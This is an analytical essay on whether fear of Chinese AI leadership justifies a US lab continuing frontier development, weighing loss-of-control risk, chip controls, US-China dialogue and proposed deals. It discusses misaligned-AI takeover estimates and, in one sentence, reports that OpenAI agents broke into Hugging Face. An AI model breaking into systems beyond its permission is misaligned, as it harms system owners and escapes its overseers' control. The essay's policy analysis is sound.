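*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, responds to Anthropic's June proposal that leading labs in several countries should be able to slow down or pause together. The team argues that a company could train a model secretly in a private data centre, that the technology might pass through several generations while governments negotiated, and that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement. The team also questions Anthropic's motives, because the company filed for a stock market listing three days before publishing the proposal and released Fable 5 five days after it.

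One sentence in the Fudan analysis supports the defenders of building: "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". The claim covers China as much as the United States, so if it is correct, a Chinese promise to match an American pause would be hard to get and to trust. But it is a generalisation by university researchers about all major powers, and Beijing's treatment of Ernie Bot is a partial exception.

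Chinese commentators were harsher about Amodei's September essay. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who thought that Amodei and his opponents in Washington shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Two days later, Global Times pointed to Anthropic's enormous computing contracts and its plan to raise $100 billion in a stock market listing, and quoted an analyst who said American companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development.

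None of the experts Qi quotes urged Chinese labs to rush ahead while the Americans paused, and none offered a matching pause. They didn't believe an American pause was coming. Chinese officials are unlikely to ease off in response to American restraint if they think it is fake. Amodei's plan may make it harder for restraint to calm China, because the Chinese commentators cite its chip controls as proof that the slowdown is aimed at China.

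### Talks between the two governments

Despite these suspicions, Xi Jinping and Trump agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little had come of that agreement.

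American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade talks that September, and the Chinese side called the exchange candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after the leaders met in Washington later that week, the White House announced that what it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but described the dialogue's subject as AI risks and benefits.

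The incident channel is for emergencies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests one government might notify the other when an autonomous agent breaks into a website or computer system. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and they would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant notification. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreements may be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow, partly because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

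The dialogue still included no commitment to slow down when Bessent described it in November. The talks show that Beijing takes some of the same accidents seriously, and they might eventually help each side learn what the other is doing. They are not evidence that Chinese labs would match an American pause.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Triolo, and Arbel and Tokson all warn that talk of a race could start one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma that sustains itself, because each country takes the other's latest investment as proof that the race is real.

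Confirming this would require evidence that Chinese policy changed after American talk of a race, in ways that commercial competition and American technical progress don't explain. For example, Beijing might pool the country's chips or tell labs to keep their best work secret. Officials might also drop safety rules and cite American statements as their reason. The strongest evidence would be a change that followed a hostile speech or policy document when no important new model had come out.

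Little of this has happened so far. In late 2026 Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were still training separate models, and Chinese labs were still releasing many of theirs for anyone to download. China has pushed harder for its own chips, but export controls explain that better than rhetoric does. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

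Belief in an AI race with China has already changed American policy, though the evidence that China is racing remains thin. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

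## Whether a Chinese gain would justify building

Someone convinced that American restraint would help China must still show that China's gain would be worse than the danger the lab adds by building (premise 4) and that nothing less risky would prevent that gain (premise 5). People who agree about the size of the American lead can still disagree about both premises.

### A danger that both countries share

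Many AI researchers worry that people will lose the ability to correct or stop very capable AI systems. If that happened at a lab in San Francisco, people in Shanghai would be in danger too, and the United States would have gained nothing by building such a system first. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a critic who calls such a contest a "suicide race". Both sides lose a suicide race if either reaches the goal, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

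Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI is an ordinary transformative technology, a country that comes second gets it a little later, as happened with electricity and cars. Coming second would be disastrous only if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that a six-month lead turned into fusion power and starships overnight. But developers would then have no time to correct a system's faults between one version and the next. Alexander therefore thinks people are most likely to lose control of AI in the cases where winning matters most.

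In an intermediate case, the first country to get a model like Claude Mythos Preview could use it to attack its rival's infrastructure, even if the model posed no threat of taking over the world. A defender can reasonably fear both such an attack and a takeover.

The usual reply to the loss-of-control objection is Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the more careful side time for safety work at the most dangerous point. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended) at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considers an optimistic case, he would still put the chance at perhaps 20%. He thinks a lead of two or three years, used well for safety work, would make the risk substantially lower, but he gives no figure and doubts that anyone will have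 such a lead. These are one person's guesses, but if they are about right, the present American lead of roughly seven months is much closer to the three-month case, in which the risk remains high. Greenblatt also warns that progress may be fastest just when a lab most wants to slow down, so cutting compute by 80% or 90% might gain it little time.

A long lead could give American labs time for safety, but it could also make war more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

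The American side may not be the more careful one, either. Far fewer people in China seem to work on controlling superintelligence, and DeepSeek's model was much easier to misuse in the American government's test. But a model that is hard to misuse can still act outside its developer's control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Chinese labs may have had similar accidents and kept quiet about them, or their models may have been too weak to cause any.

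### Weighing the two dangers

A simple formula shows how the danger of losing control trades off against the danger of Chinese leadership. Suppose that a future in which people keep control and the United States leads has a value of 1, and a future in which they lose control has a value of 0. Let *v* be the value of a future in which people keep control and China leads. If *p* is the chance of losing control and *q* is the chance that China leads, the expected value is

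(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*(1 − *v*)).

In an invented example, *p* is 20% and *q* is 10% if the lab keeps building, and restraint raises *q* to 15%. The table shows how far restraint would have to lower *p* to offset the greater chance of Chinese leadership.

| Value of a Chinese-led future (*v*) | Fall in *p* needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 4.7 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 percentage points |
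| 0.9 | 0.4 percentage points |

In this example, even someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be as bad as losing control should prefer restraint if it lowers the danger by five points. Safer AI is a benefit whichever country leads, while restraint causes Chinese leadership in only five cases in a hundred. It would make little difference if China were more careless. If the chance of losing control were 30% under Chinese leadership and 20% under American leadership, the figure in the middle row would rise only to 2.4 points.

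A defender could reply that the lab's exit would raise *p*, because its safety research reduces the danger more than its other work increases it. If so, the lab should keep building whether or not China would gain, and the argument about China is unnecessary.

### What Chinese leadership would mean

Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks American companies are trying to prevent. Amodei adds that if those projects avoided disaster, they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that democracies need their own drones and cyber defences, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He would ask whether the supposed advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and would survive the next model release. He also thinks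 Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI in general will escape human control while assuming that AI in China will obey the government.

Bauschard himself gives an example of a lead that would matter, one that let China launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that the United States could neither detect nor recover from. His point that military power depends on manufacturing may even strengthen Amodei's case, because China already has the factories and could probably turn a lead in models into drones faster than the United States could. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* replied that a sufficiently capable AI could supply the know-how for the United States to industrialise quickly, though shortages of some resources would remain.

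Mateusz doubts that even a large advantage would let one country dictate to another. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to install the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted contact, though Mateusz concedes that industrial countries have little to gain there. These cases are equally evidence that the United States could not easily dominate China, so they weaken the hope for an American lead as well as the fear of a Chinese one.

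Repression within China is easier to imagine than Chinese world domination. An autocrat today needs soldiers, police and censors, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI systems that did their work would make a government much harder to overthrow, so it could stay in power far longer than past dictatorships did. People in China would be most at risk. The case for a wider threat needs separate evidence, such as China's designs on Taiwan, because a government that oppresses its own people isn't necessarily aggressive abroad.

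*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay by a writer who isn't American, compares the two countries in more detail than Amodei does. The writer tentatively expects people to live fairly well in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party. Leaders who could not be overthrown might have less reason to police speech, though the writer admits that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. The writer sees the main loss as moral progress. Over recent centuries, societies have come to care more about peasants, women, minorities and animals, and the writer thinks open societies are better at taking up such ideas. Taiwan has a similar cultural heritage and is much more liberal, so the writer attributes China's lack of openness to its political system rather than its culture.

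Alexander puts *v* close to 1. He thinks a technological singularity would bring so much wealth that almost any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let people live as they liked. That assumes a lot about a ruler whom nobody could remove.

Others don't accept that American leadership would be better. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asks whether anyone has properly justified the assumption. Some commenters point to American courts, elections and a free press, which make it easier to learn of a reckless decision and reverse it. One commenter thinks China would share the wealth from AI more equally, and another answers that Xi Jinping has spoken against what he calls "welfarism". A small group could also use AI to take power in the United States. Mateusz warns that the race could concentrate power in this way and erode the democracy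 it was supposed to protect.

In the most useful reply to Tomás B., a commenter says that people hardly ever choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is between an American AGI that China matches six to 12 months later and one that China matches three to six months later. If so, most of what people say about Chinese leadership is irrelevant, and a defender of the argument would have to show how much harm the shorter lead would do.

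### An argument that any lab can use

The claim that China would otherwise lead is not about safety, so it would justify a careless American lab as well as a careful one. A Foreign Affairs article that Mateusz quotes shows that executives at quite different companies have used it. In May 2023, Sam Altman warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China progress faster. That month Alexandr Wang, then an AI entrepreneur, said the United States had to "move fastest". Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, and in November 2026 he published an essay warning of people losing control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

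A Chinese lab can make the same argument about the United States. An engineer at DeepSeek might worry about AI but conclude that if her company held back, the lead would stay with a government she distrusts. She could cite the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", quoted in MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). American officials restrict their country's best models partly because they fear that Chinese users would use them to attack American infrastructure. MacCarthy reports that Chinese leaders have the same fear about the United States, and that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

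The argument could be correct despite this symmetry. If American leadership would be better, an engineer at Anthropic who uses the argument is right and the one at DeepSeek is wrong. But both will act on what they believe, and each can point to the other's work as a reason to go faster. A defender of the argument has to weigh that reaction against building, even if only one of the engineers is right.

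Defenders of Anthropic might answer that it offers more than being an American company. It does safety research that other companies can use, and it can set an example, as it tried to do by committing to embedded evaluators. It might also handle a dangerous model more carefully than its rivals would. These may be good reasons for Anthropic to exist, but they rest on a comparison with the next American lab and would be just as good if China had no AI industry.

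The two arguments can be combined. America's lead over China provides time for safety work, and a careful lab in first place is more likely to use that time. But the lead belongs to the American industry as a whole. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would pass it. Anthropic would have to persuade its rivals to slow down too, or persuade the government to make them. That is the argument from influence again, and it depends on whether building frontier models gives a lab influence it couldn't get another way.

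### Chip controls and security

The United States has other ways to protect its lead. Chip controls are the most important, because the American advantage in chips has made the country's lead in AI possible, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points out. The November 2026 rule limits what foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies and requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. VOA reports that some operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

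The controls have several weaknesses. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry, with Beijing's encouragement (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). American officials complained about this to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July but got no concrete commitments. The controls also add to the pressure for self-reliance. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese labs to depend more on domestic chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

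China can retaliate too. The Wire China reports that in autumn 2025 it restricted shipments of rare earths, which American industry needs, and Washington had to delay a major expansion of its export controls.

A defender can fairly say that measures with so many gaps may not be enough, but the gaps don't show that the United States needs another frontier lab, because Anthropic's exit would not widen them. Anthropic might argue that without its lobbying, Washington would adopt weaker controls, but GZERO Media attributes the November rule to public anger over a scandal at Nvidia and its sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China.

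Better security at the labs would protect the lead directly. Greenblatt, like Parrack, doubts that a lead is worth much without good security, and each additional frontier lab gives Chinese spies another target. Greenblatt adds that the United States could also steal from China and so might not have to race to keep up, though it would be strange to base national policy on that.

Government-backed pacing would slow every American lab at once, so a careful company wouldn't lose its place to a careless American rival. Before the September talks between Washington and Beijing, the Center for American Progress argued that pacing by both countries requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It also argued that important groups may not engage with the idea until at least one of the two governments treats it as a possibility.

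### Two proposals for a deal with China

An agreement with China could remove the need for a lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that anyone can copy software at almost no cost. If each country always had the other's best model, neither could use AI to dominate the other. They think an agreement to give up AI would fail because both countries would miss out on too much in medicine, science and wealth. A promise to share models would require little sacrifice, but either country could share a weak model and keep a better one secret.

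They therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged lab the best in the world. The governments would direct their AI investment to it and give it more compute than any other lab. The lab would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Each country would get roughly half the compute for running the models, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies of it.

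The joint lab makes cheating harder, because a secret project would have to beat the best-funded lab in the world. But researchers could take what they learned there to a secret project at home, and each government would still have to check that the other wasn't hiding chips. The United States would also give up a lot by splitting compute equally, since Parrack estimates that it now has about nine times as much as China.

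In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose a pacing agreement, under which both countries would slow AI development, backed by a US threat. They argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, most obviously by restricting its supply of chips and rented computing power. Washington would then give up the throttling in exchange for China's agreement to slow down. China might refuse if it expected to catch up by racing, but the threat makes racing less attractive because China would have fewer chips.

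For the threat to work, Beijing has to believe that Washington will carry it out if China refuses and drop it if China agrees. Washington tightened its controls in November without asking for a slowdown in return, which may have led Beijing to expect restrictions whatever it does. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

A threat can get China to negotiate, but each government would still need a way to verify that the other's labs had slowed down. The Fudan team's worry about secret training applies here too. If Washington relaxed its chip controls as a reward, China would also have more compute to break the agreement with. Greenblatt thinks some agreements would be much easier to enforce, such as one in which each country destroys a large part of its compute. Inspectors can count destroyed chips more easily than they can monitor research, though they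 would still have to look for hidden chips.

Neither government seems close to such a deal, so a lab that has to decide this year can't count on a treaty. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said the agreement wouldn't affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

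### Who profits from the argument

The companies that warn about China also make money by building AI. Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing a stock market listing and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the listing.

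Karpf doesn't think embedded evaluators will solve the problem. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside engineers who earn far more than they do, and might often apply for jobs there themselves. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as an independent check on Enron.

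An argument can be true even if it serves the company making it. Nvidia long argued that the United States should sell China chips to keep it dependent on American technology, while Anthropic argues that competition with China is a reason to withhold them. Each position suits the company that holds it, so a reader can't tell from motive which is right. GZERO Media more usefully checks the facts, answering Nvidia that China already depends on American chips and is investing heavily in its own anyway.

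Anthropic's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. Anyone can test the leading Chinese models, so its honesty about the size of the gap matters little. But only Anthropic knows how dangerous its unreleased models are, and nobody knows whether it would stop if it had the time. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers suggests that it sometimes puts its stated aims ahead of revenue, but stopping at the frontier could cost it far more.

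### What a defender must still show

A defender who accepts these objections can still justify building, but must rely less on China and more on showing that the lab makes the American industry safer by enough to outweigh the danger of its own research. The lab could make that claim more credible by stating in advance which test results would make it stop, how much of its lead it would give up, and which outsiders could publish their findings without its permission.

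The defender also needs to estimate the harm that would follow if China narrowed the gap by a few months, since one lab's restraint is much more likely to do that than to put China in the lead. If chip controls, better security or industry-wide rules could prevent most of that harm, the defender has to explain why those measures would work less well without this particular company.
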